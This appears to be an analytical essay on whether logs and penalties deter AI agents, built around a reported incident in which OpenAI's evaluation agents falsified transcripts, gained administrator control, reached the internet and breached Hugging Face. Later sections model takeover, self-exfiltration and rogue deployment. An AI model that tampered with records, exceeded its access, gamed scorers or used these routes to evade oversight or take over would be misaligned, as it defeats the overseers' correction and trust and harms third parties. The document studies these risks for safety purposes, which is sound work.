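OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company over three visits. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, each a stored record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

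The researchers took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI responded.

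The later visits changed the findings considerably. The transcripts available on the second visit held about 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity, and the final set held a little over 90 per cent. On the third visit, the researchers discovered the small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which an earlier scan for deception had missed. Agents also tried to erase earlier entries, but the researchers found no case where this worked.

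OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Either those logs differ from the transcripts it gave the researchers, or its review missed what the researchers found.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the researchers had to rely on AI agents to search and summarise it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The researchers did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The researchers' counts of how often agents did or thought something are therefore less certain than the main sequence of events, which Hugging Face also documented.

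### An audit that never took place

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it. But they had read the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the assigned flaw.

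This belief had a strong effect. The agents called a run "poisoned" once the calculated flag had appeared in its transcript, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task. Agents that already had a correct answer treated it as unusable because they expected something to read the log. (The researchers did not establish what most of them finally submitted, since many runs ended abruptly.)

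However, the agents set out to defeat the audit instead of reporting that their tasks were impossible. Some tried to replace the program they had to attack with an easier version, while others worked on altering their transcripts or interfering with the scorer. They turned to Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

The AI analysts classified the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking a solution or other agents' transcripts, and 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely.

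Without the imagined audit, many of these agents would probably have submitted the calculated flag and stopped, which would have been cheating but would not have harmed another company. Expecting someone to read the record discouraged them from this small offence but gave them a motive for a much larger one. It also left "poisoned" agents with little more to lose by doing worse, which is a failure of marginal deterrence.

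### Agents near the end of their runs

Each agent had a limited computation budget, and its run ended when it used up the budget or submitted its answer. The group wanted to try experiments that might crash an agent's run or ruin its task but would mostly help the other agents. One coordinating agent, which gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, often appointed a long-running agent as a recruiter. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. They also told agents that believed they were disqualified that they had no score to lose.

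One such agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently went ahead. A different agent still had a very large budget but thought it had already been disqualified. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." In an earlier test, a volunteer with a small remaining budget fell silent immediately afterwards, and the others posted warnings not to repeat what it had done.

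Agents with more to lose could be more careful. The first agent to propose leaving a script behind to report on the scorer removed its own script minutes before submitting. It had decided that the experiment would add little and might spoil its submission.

These cases partly fit the theory of the final period, because agents with nothing ahead of them took risks that others avoided. But a player in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma defects for its own gain, whereas these agents gave up the rest of their runs to help other agents. A penalty on such a run would hardly have deterred them, though a credible threat to the whole group's success might have done more.

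It is unclear why the agents were so helpful to one another. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes the habit spread to improvised channels.

The attack as a whole does not show the same pattern. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) compared agents that were on the board at the same moment and found that the median attacker and the median non-attacker had times left within 0.2 hours of each other. One run in five also ended in the same fifteen minutes, so this episode cannot show whether agents near the end of their runs were more likely to attack.

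### A threshold for attacking

Graber modeled the decision to attack as a mean field game, in which each of many similar agents responds to what the population as a whole does rather than to particular individuals. The model starts with an agent that has already seen the calculated flag. The agent passes unless someone audits its transcript before it can alter the record.

Let π be the probability that the agent assigns to an audit. If it does nothing, it passes with probability 1 − π. Suppose that attacking for a short time gives it a chance r of fixing its record. This is useful only if there is an audit, so the expected gain is πr. Attacking also carries a perceived hazard h, the chance that someone catches the agent and ends its run with a score of zero. That would cost it the pass it might otherwise have had, so the expected loss is (1 − π)h. Attacking is worthwhile only if

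πr > (1 − π)h,

which is the same as

π > h/(h + r).

In the full model, h and r are rates over time, and r combines what one attacker can do to the record with a weight for what the group can do. Graber proves that no agent attacks if π is at or below the threshold. If π is above it, some agents will normally attack, though not necessarily all.

With h at 0.1 and r at 0.4, the threshold is 0.1/0.5, or 20 per cent. An agent that puts the chance of an audit at 10 per cent expects to gain 0.04 and lose 0.09, so it does not attack. At 50 per cent, it expects to gain 0.2 and lose 0.05, so it attacks. If the group's power over the record, r, falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. If nobody can alter the record, r is 0 and the threshold is 0.1/0.1, or 100 per cent, so an agent that is less than certain of an audit will not attack.

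The hazard matters less as π rises, because an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by being caught. A more credible audit therefore makes attacking more attractive whenever the agent thinks it can reach the evidence. Graber points out that OpenAI got the worst combination, because its evaluation provoked an attack on the audit but had none of an audit's benefits. The ExploitGym paper describes a check on how agents obtain the flag, so the agents had good reason to expect one, but OpenAI's version did not include it.

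Announcing that nobody will check would remove the incentive but make the evaluation pointless. Carrying out the check would not help, because the agents already believed it would happen. Graber prefers to put the record beyond the agents' reach. Principals can also raise the perceived hazard with decoys, such as a false password that no legitimate task requires and that sets off an alarm when an agent uses it. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the threshold in the first example from 20 to 50 per cent.

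Graber acknowledges that the result for an unalterable record is nearly true by definition, since altering the record is the only thing an attack can achieve in the model. The real agents also sought solutions, credentials and shared infrastructure, and an unalterable record would not have removed those reasons to attack.

The agents' estimate of r also matters. The researchers found no agent that managed to erase an earlier entry, yet agents kept trying. Principals would have to make the record secure and convince the agents that it is secure.

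### What the model cannot explain

Graber tested several versions of the model against the timing of each agent's actions. For about 32 hours on 9 and 10 July, roughly 22 per cent of the agents on the board were working on the attack. After the discoveries of 11 July, the share rose to 92 per cent over about 13 hours. In all, Graber counts 684 attackers among 1,206 agents.

The model cannot generate the discoveries that caused this rise. It treats agents as interchangeable, but about a dozen leading agents made the breakthroughs, sometimes on another agent's instructions. When Graber made progress depend on how many agents were attacking, the simulated agents tended to wait for others to do the work, and the simulated timing was wrong. The model is useful mainly for describing the hundreds of agents that followed the leaders.

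The most successful versions take the times of the discoveries from the record and let agents differ widely in how likely they think an audit is. The agents most convinced that an audit will happen attack early, others join as discoveries make the record seem easier to reach, and a few never do. These versions reproduce five of the six features that Graber looked for. One of them has no interaction between agents, which suggests that a shared response to news can explain the rush to join without copying.

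They still have too few agents attacking at the end, 76 to 84 per cent compared with the actual 92. They also do not account for the 28 attackers that stopped while their runs continued. Most importantly, nobody measured the agents' beliefs. Graber chose the spread of beliefs that best fitted the record, so the good fit shows only that the explanation is possible. The formula is more useful as a warning about credible audits of reachable records than as a way to predict how many agents will attack.

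### Why exposure did not deter the agents

The agents never got beyond OpenAI's reach, so the final-period objection does not explain why deterrence failed.

However, any penalty would have come too late for individual runs. Graber calculates that the median agent had 16.7 hours left when it first read the message board, while OpenAI took nine days to begin containment. By then a penalty could fall only on the model or its later copies, which would not deter an agent that pursued only its own score.

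The agents do not seem to have made even this calculation. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. In their written reasoning, they openly discussed plans to deceive the scorer. The scorer did not read their transcripts, but OpenAI was storing them, and human investigators later read them.

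The agents also did not think their conduct was permitted. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and a few changed course for ethical reasons. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a compromised account because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But such doubts rarely stopped the agents. The scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it.

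The case is strong evidence that exposure alone does not deter. It is much weaker evidence about explicit penalties, because the agents' expectations were mainly about disqualification by a scorer, not about what people might do after reading the log. The purchasing models that Okamoto and colleagues tested often responded to a stated fine, but a score in a hacking test is a very different incentive.

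Ordinary safeguards may matter more than fear of punishment. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software that accompany its public products could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Those experiments tested a known kind of misconduct, so they do not show that the same safeguards would stop an unfamiliar kind.

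### Missed warnings and late correction

Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the software store asking for a missing file, and other agents soon began leaving notes there too. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the store as a message board and accessing the internet, which was forbidden.

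On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the store. An alert came the next day, but on-call staff judged it not serious enough to stop the run. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials, installed a fresh copy and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had still not understood why the message board mattered, and agents built a new one on 8 July.

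The repair had changed the store but not the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the weeks when agents could use the old message board and reach the internet. Training had rewarded some of the model's shortcuts. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

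When OpenAI later reviewed the stored reasoning, it found that unauthorised probing of its systems had become more common during training. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about as frequent but had become more serious. A similar review in June might have warned OpenAI that closing one channel would lead the model to look for another.

OpenAI did not discover the attack by monitoring what its agents did to Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service.

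From then on, the records helped OpenAI act quickly. On 20 July staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 parts of the store that agents had used for messages, and blocked ExploitGym from running. Five days later OpenAI shut down the research model and the models derived from it. It also used the stored reasoning to identify which behaviours its training had been rewarding, so that it could change the training of later models.

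This correction depended on evidence that the agents might have been able to change. By 19 July they had administrator access to the systems that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered it in any important way, but cannot rule it out. Also on 19 July, new agents running on a different model used a key that earlier agents had left in the store to regain administrator control.

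OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its models' reasoning to more of its training and testing. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight and assumes that the team would have acted on the alert, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do.

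## Takeover, escape and irreversible single acts

Nine days after agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could still shut them down. The final-period objection is about acts after which nobody could shut the agent down. Of takeover, escape and irreversible acts, only takeover clearly fits. Suppose the firm's systems agent is considering three plans. It could lock every human out, which would leave nobody to punish it. It could copy itself to a rented server, and the firm would keep all its powers but would first have to find the copy. Or it could erase the firm's only archive. That loss would be permanent, but the agent would still be running on the firm's machines, where anyone could switch it off.

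### The odds a takeover has to beat

A takeover can fail, and an agent whose attempt fails is punishable again. Let V be what success would bring the agent beyond what it has now, and L what it would lose if the principals stopped it while they still had reach. Let q be the chance, as the agent sees it, that they do stop it. If every attempt ends in one of these two ways, the agent expects to gain (1 − q)V and to lose qL. The penalty deters it only if the expected loss is larger, which means

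q > V/(V + L).

With V at 1,000 and L at 10, q has to exceed 1,000/1,010, or 99 per cent. An agent that sees a 2 per cent chance of success will try. Doubling L to 20 barely helps, because the threshold only falls to 98 per cent. It would fall to 50 per cent if L equalled V, but principals can take from an agent only what it already has, and a takeover promises far more than that. (A very cautious agent would want better odds.)

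The same rule explains the systems agent's earlier choice about the lockout, which had a 95 per cent chance of failing. The agent refrained while it had a clean record, because the threshold was then 81 per cent. Once it expected to lose its place anyway, the threshold rose to 98 per cent, above the lockout's chance of failing.

A log can raise q only if someone reads it and reacts before the takeover is complete. The agent may also misjudge q. If many agents could attempt a takeover and each estimates q separately, the first to try will probably be one that overrates its chances. Such an agent is hard to deter, but its attempt is also likely to fail, and the principals would then have warning about the others.

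### When confronting humans pays

The formula takes V as given, but Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives the value of a takeover from how patient an AI is and how likely humans are to shut it down. The AI in this model earns a reward of 1 in every period and has no objection to harming humans. While humans are in charge, they shut it down with probability p in each period. The AI values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward now. Staying under human control is therefore worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

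If the AI confronts humans instead, it pays a one-off cost C and earns nothing in that period, but is then safe for ever. That is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. Confrontation pays whenever C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

When γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, obedience is worth 50.25 periods' reward and safety is worth 99, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 periods' reward to get rid of human control. A less patient AI, with γ at 0.9 and p at 10 per cent, would give up only 3.7. If γ and p were both 0.5, the AI would not rebel even if it had to give up nothing beyond the one period's reward it would miss by rebelling, because it values later rewards too little to make up for that loss.

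Saklakov concludes that peace is unstable if an AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. This conclusion assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Saklakov also argues that checking an advanced AI's incentives may be computationally intractable, in which case humans would seldom know whether they had reason to shut it down.

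The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail, and failure means shutdown, the patient AI in the first example needs a 51 per cent chance of success before rebelling is worthwhile, even if rebelling does not itself reduce its reward. That is far above the 1 per cent in the earlier calculation. The threshold is so high because Saklakov's AI gains only safety from a takeover and earns the same reward afterwards. If it could earn ten times as much without people in the way, a 5 per cent chance would be enough.

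Records have no role in the model, because p, the risk of shutdown per period, is the same however the AI behaves. If the principals used their logs to tell well-behaved AIs from badly behaved ones, and this cut a well-behaved AI's risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, C* would fall from 48.75 to about 8. Accurate records can therefore weaken the motive for a takeover by making obedience safer, as well as by making a penalty possible. But obedience is safer only if developers do not retire well-behaved models to make room for better ones.

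### What an unpunishable AI might leave to humans

An AI that nobody can punish might still restrain itself for its own reasons. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) starts with the AI that buys zinc because humans can punish theft, then removes humans' power to punish in stages.

At first there are several such AIs. If one of them takes everything, people move their production to a rival's territory. Then there is only one, and people have nowhere to go, but if it leaves them nothing they have no reason to produce much next year. In both cases the AI does better by taking a moderate share in every period than by taking everything once, provided that

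δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the AI gets by taking everything, s is what it can get in each later period after doing so, T is the moderate share, and δ is the AI's patience, on the same scale as γ. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI holds back when δ is at least two thirds.

Thompson's last case is an AI that will deal with people only once. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live. The AI cannot steal goods that have not been made, so if it is patient enough, it pays people in advance to make them. Thompson concludes that an AI will take everything only if it is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

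All of this requires the AI to want what humans produce. Thompson argues that even an AI better than people at making zinc would leave the zinc to them, because its own computing time is worth more on harder problems. That is a reason not to waste human labour, but the AI might want the land and energy that people use. Suppose taxing humans yields 40 per period. The AI could instead forgo one period's tax and spend 500 on machines that use the same land and energy to yield 60 per period from then on. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, taxation is worth 800 and replacement 640. With δ at 0.99, taxation is worth 4,000 and replacement 5,440. In Thompson's model patience protects people from theft, but in this example the more patient AI replaces them.

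Thompson suggests that if an AI needs nothing from people, they might pay it to limit the damage it does to them. But they would need something to pay with and a way to hold the AI to the bargain.

Even if Thompson is right, the result does little for deterrence. People would be better off under an AI that taxed them for ever than under one that took everything, but the AI would still have taken over. Thompson's reasoning extends to an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy enough to work. A takeover that leaves a productive population to tax may also be worth more to the AI, which would raise V.

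### Recorded steps before a takeover

Both papers treat the takeover as a single decision, but it would probably take months, and most of the steps would leave records that people could act on while they were still in charge.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has described how an AI company's own agents might escape its oversight, most fully in an interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. In her scenario, the agents first obtain an ordinary employee's access and use it to start other agents with monitoring switched off. There might be a hundred or ten thousand of these, using too small a share of the company's computers for anyone to notice. They interfere with the systems that could expose them, including the AI agents that staff would use to investigate.

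Meanwhile, the company trains new models every few weeks. The hidden agents recruit each one, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. As the company hands more of its research to AI, the agents gain control of how later models are developed. By then, governments and armies may depend on those models too.

In the interview, Cotra thought agents might already be capable of the first step and, if not, quite likely would be within six months unless security improved dramatically. The forecast was about hidden agents, not a completed takeover.

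METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed that first step at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust against security measures. It expected this to change substantially within months. Companies could leave the exercise without an announcement, and METR set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions. At that time, a company that found hidden agents could probably still have shut them down.

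The 99 per cent threshold is much easier to reach when a takeover takes many steps. Suppose a takeover requires 26 weekly steps, each a recorded deviation, and auditors have the same independent chance each week of recognising the step and stopping the agent. A 16 per cent weekly chance is enough to stop 99 per cent of attempts. With 100 weekly steps, a 4.5 per cent chance is enough.

But this calculation applies to an agent deciding whether to begin. An agent that has completed half of the 26 steps has a 90 per cent chance of being caught in the rest, which is below the threshold, so it carries on. Auditors can counter this by rereading old entries, because the agent can then still be caught for the early steps.

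A shared blind spot weakens deterrence more. If there is a 2 per cent chance that auditors cannot recognise this kind of plan at all, q can never exceed 98 per cent, however many steps the plan has, and an agent with 1,000 to gain and 10 to lose will try. The log would not deter the agent, but it could still provide excellent protection, since the auditors might stop nearly 98 attempts in 100.

Cotra gives reasons to expect such blind spots. AI investigators already make odd mistakes, so if hidden agents corrupted them, staff might mistake the resulting errors for ordinary sloppiness. Cotra also thinks that if the July agents had expected human reviewers instead of an automated scorer, they would probably have tried just as hard to fool them, perhaps by reading staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed. Other OpenAI agents gave themselves away on 19 July by making a lot of noise as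 soon as they had administrator access, but a more careful group could avoid that mistake.

### Preparing with permission

An agent might avoid all of these risks by doing nothing forbidden until the last day. The systems agent's job is to manage passwords, install updates and repair the monitoring software. If it works well for a year, the firm will probably give it more access without being asked. Its log will look like an honest administrator's, and no auditor can penalise a step the firm approved.

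Saklakov's AI has no reason to wait like this, because its takeover is certain to succeed at a fixed cost. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis becomes more complex if waiting improves the odds. Take the patient AI again, and suppose that freedom would multiply its reward by ten and that rebelling had no cost. An attempt now, with a 10 per cent chance of success, is worth 99, while waiting 20 periods for a 60 per cent chance is worth about 414.

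Waiting is less attractive to an AI that expects its principals to replace it soon. If the chance of shutdown is 10 per cent per period instead of 1 per cent, waiting is worth only 67, so the AI tries at once and fails nine times out of ten. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also warns that systems which know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. Frequent replacement therefore seems to cause earlier and weaker attempts. It is worthwhile if people can survive those attempts, but it conflicts with the advice from Saklakov's model to make obedience safe for the AI.

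A longer wait also gives people more time to notice that something is wrong. Cotra accepts this but is not convinced it helps much, and doubts that a hidden group of agents is any more likely to be caught if AI progress takes twice as long.

But an agent that takes only permitted actions is limited by the permissions it has. Cotra's sequence includes many forbidden steps, such as launching unapproved agents, disabling monitors and tampering with training data. The systems agent could avoid such steps only because the firm had given it control of passwords, updates and monitoring. If one agent manages access, another keeps the logs and permissions expire unless a person renews them, no agent can lock the firm out without first doing something unauthorized that auditors could find. Several agents could pool their permissions, but they would have to communicate, and their messages would also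 be evidence.

### A copy outside

In self-exfiltration, an AI system copies itself to computers that its developer does not control. The developer keeps its powers, so it can still switch off every machine it owns and call the police, but it may not know where the copy is.

In 2024 METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that company policies have since given it less weight. Anthropic first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then only as a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not hold up releases.

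Capabilities, by contrast, increased. Air and colleagues told agents to break into a server with a known type of weakness, steal its login details and install a working copy of an AI model there, with no human help. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

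The Claude and GPT models installed copies of Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download. To copy themselves, they would first have had to steal their own weights from their developers, which the experiment did not test. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and the best of them, small enough to run on a single high-end processor, succeeded in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, that model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next target.

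Each target had one easy weakness and no further defences, and the researchers had already arranged for each machine to find the next. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the group behind the experiment, said that soon nobody might be able to shut down a rogue AI. An expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* replied that the test environments were "like soft jelly". Both could be right, since poorly defended servers exist but few of them can run a frontier model. Developers have since released stronger models, so the success rates are probably out of date.

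Adding up scores on separate skills may not be a reliable way to update estimates of a model's ability to replicate. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates this ability from success rates on sub-tasks that could together make up replication. In experiments by Air and colleagues, one Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of runs but found the files to copy in only 26 per cent. Most of that drop occurred when one agent handed the job to another, a step that tests of separate skills could easily miss.

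### Finding and starving an escaped copy

How far escape defeats deterrence depends on how long the escaped copy expects to survive. Suppose an agent values staying in service at 1 a month and values each month at 95 per cent of the one before, so its whole future in service is worth 20. If the principals shut down the original after an escape and never find the copy, the agent gains by escaping whenever freedom is worth more than 1 a month. If they have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding and stopping the copy, freedom has to be worth more than about 4.8 a month, so even a late and uncertain penalty makes escape less attractive.

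A copy that makes further copies is harder to contain. If the principals eliminate a fifth of the copies every month, the population survives as long as the remaining copies grow in number by more than a quarter each month. The Qwen model spread far faster than that between prepared machines. On the open internet, it would need a steady supply of suitable processors, which principals can try to cut off.

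Gruetzemacher describes a short self-exfiltration window in which an escaped system still depends on identifiable computers and has no backup elsewhere. Authorities can then act against a single facility. Once the system has spread, they may have to close cloud regions, divide up networks or, as a last resort, shut down electricity, with catastrophic effects on food, water and medical care. A log is most useful during the window, because it can show which passwords the agent took and which machines it contacted.

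Containing a system also does not necessarily eliminate it. Gruetzemacher suggests that an AI could hide pieces of its weights on many household devices, together with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when restrictions end. People might then have to replace much of the equipment or keep it disconnected. Something similar happened on a small scale in July. According to Hugging Face's technical report, as quoted in the *Ajeya Cotra* interview, the agents had built a self-restarting fleet of programs across 11 machines, so deleting the programs would not have stopped it. The company had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters.

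Gruetzemacher argues that strong containment plans would deter an AI from trying to escape human control, but only if it believed that people would use them. A government's threat to shut down its networks is not credible if a shutdown would harm it more than tolerating a rogue AI. Food reserves and independent power supplies would make the threat more credible by reducing the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher also proposes physical shutdown controls that no software can bypass, and robots that stop unless human-controlled systems keep renewing their authorisation. Such measures could let people regain control in some cases where they otherwise never could, though with great losses. The argument for deterrence is untested, and it leaves out the problem of detecting an escape.

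Cotra worries less about escaped copies than about agents that stay inside the company, where they have far more computing power and can influence each new model. The company can still act against these agents if someone finds them. But they might also set up an outside helper without copying themselves, by giving instructions to a freely available model on a rented machine. The company could then punish the agents but not the helper.

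### Lasting harm by an agent within reach

In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent deleted a file that another team was still using. If there was no backup, the loss was permanent, but the deletion did not protect the agent from consequences. An agent that published a secret or released a pathogen might be just as likely to face consequences, because it would still be running on its developer's computers even though the harm was irreversible.

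Such an agent is in principle no harder to deter than a thief, because Becker's condition compares the expected penalty with the agent's gain, regardless of the harm to others. Suppose that releasing a pathogen would remove an obstacle worth 5 to an agent, but that investigators would have a 50 per cent chance of tracing the release to it, in which case it would lose a future worth 19. The expected penalty is 9.5, which exceeds the gain of 5, so the agent refrains. This calculation would be the same if the release killed millions of people, unless the deaths made investigation or punishment less likely.

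Even rare failures of deterrence are unacceptable when a single act can be catastrophic. Suppose 10,000 agents are each capable of a release, and the threat of a penalty restrains each of them with 99.9 per cent reliability. On average, ten will still go ahead. If the offence were a theft of 100 dollars, the total loss would be only 1,000 dollars. To hold the chance of even one release to 1 per cent, the failure rate would have to be about one in a million per agent. The purchasing experiments give no evidence that penalties can be that reliable, since changing the wording of a fine could turn perfect compliance into frequent violations.

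Retraining the model afterwards would not help the victims. Penalties also cannot deter an agent that causes a release by mistake, or one that is helping a human criminal and has no future plans of its own.

Some irreversible acts would also leave the principals unable to punish the agent. A pathogen might kill or scatter the people who could do so, which would make its release part of a takeover. The agent might not even have to release it. If it could credibly threaten to do so whenever anyone tried to shut it down, it might deter its principals from switching it off, even though they still could.

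Principals have to intervene before these acts cause harm. Making a pathogen requires materials and equipment, and an agent would have to order them or persuade someone else to. Gruetzemacher recommends monitoring the equipment that bioengineering requires, which would work against terrorists as well as AI systems. A log of the agent's orders would help only if a reviewer could hold a suspicious order until someone had checked it.

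## How much of the risk falls in each class

Logs deter theft and failed rebellions much better than they deter takeovers, so their value depends on how much of the danger comes from each. No known expert survey divides the risk this way, so anyone who wants the shares has to infer them from surveys that divide it differently.

### Five scenarios from 2020

The closest match to this question is a survey that Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56 per cent). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause. A sixth option covered everything else.

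| Scenario | What happens | Closest class |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Takeover |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Drift or takeover |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people permanently lose some influence | Drift |
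| War | Humans fight a war that AI has made worse | None |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | None |

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for the "other" option. The means were 15 to 18 per cent for the scenarios and 25 per cent for "other". Individual answers varied much more than these averages. The middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ran from 5 to 20 per cent, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Respondents also had low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

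The shares don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that the group's median estimate of that likelihood was about 10 per cent, with individual answers from 0.1 to 100 per cent.

These opinions date from more than two years before ChatGPT, and they were already changing. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues suggested that newer scenarios might have taken some of its share, even though it had not become less plausible in itself.

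### Where the scenarios do not fit

The influence-seeking scenario is the hardest to place, because people could act on the logs throughout the long build-up but not after the sudden break. It counts as drift if classified by the build-up, but as takeover if classified by the ending. Published taxonomies offer little help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds their categories fairly subjective. It describes one taxonomy that divides existential risks into decisive and accumulative ones, but a slow build-up to a sudden break is hard to place there too. Some polls don't distinguish how the catastrophe comes about. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, for example, tells respondents to count gradual disempowerment that ends in extinction as extinction.

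War and misuse fit none of the classes, because the AI does what its principal wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, separates such cases from takeover by a misaligned AI. Its examples include an aligned AI that fights an extinction-level war, AI tools that make a totalitarian state permanently stable, and automated research that helps terrorists build weapons in secret. No agent deviates in these cases, so there is no agent to deter. A log might still deter the humans, if it could identify a terrorist to the police. It would not deter a ruler who controlled both the log and the courts. (A weapons system that escalated a war against orders would be a different matter, and would belong with the irreversible acts.)

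The survey supports only a rough split. If each of the five scenarios gets 15 per cent, the low end of the means, and "other" gets 25, war and misuse together account for 30 per cent, and the three scenarios in which AI systems escape human control account for 45. Takeover makes up 15 of those 45 points if the influence-seeking scenario counts as drift, and 30 if it counts as takeover.

Small repeated deviations and partial defections get no share of the risk because the survey covers only final outcomes. A theft of 100 dollars or a failed escape does not end civilisation by itself, so it is left out, even if thousands of such acts contributed to the outcome.

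Clarke and colleagues also defined catastrophe very broadly, to include disasters that better use of AI would have prevented, such as a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have averted. Logs of what AI agents do would not deter such disasters.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys are larger but fit the classes no better. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no new measures against it. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, a much lower threshold than in the 2020 survey.

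Dangerous AI capabilities got 21.5 per cent, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0, centralisation of power 18.0 and misaligned AI about 17. These figures are not shares of a total, since 18 of the 24 risks got at least 10 per cent and one disaster could count under several headings. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, would fit both of the top two. The misaligned AI category is also broad, ranging from minor deviations such as gaming a reward to escape and self-proliferation.

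With "pragmatic" countermeasures, the figure for misaligned AI fell to 9 per cent. This drop doesn't show that logs would help, because Saeri and colleagues didn't specify the countermeasures and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different ones.

Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. When asked where resources should go, 43 of them wanted more work on the risk of humans seizing power with AI's help, while the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. The question was about extra resources, so the answers partly reflect which problems the attendees thought were neglected. Still, the answers are another sign that much of what worries experts lies outside all the classes, because an AI that helps a dictator is obeying its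 principal.

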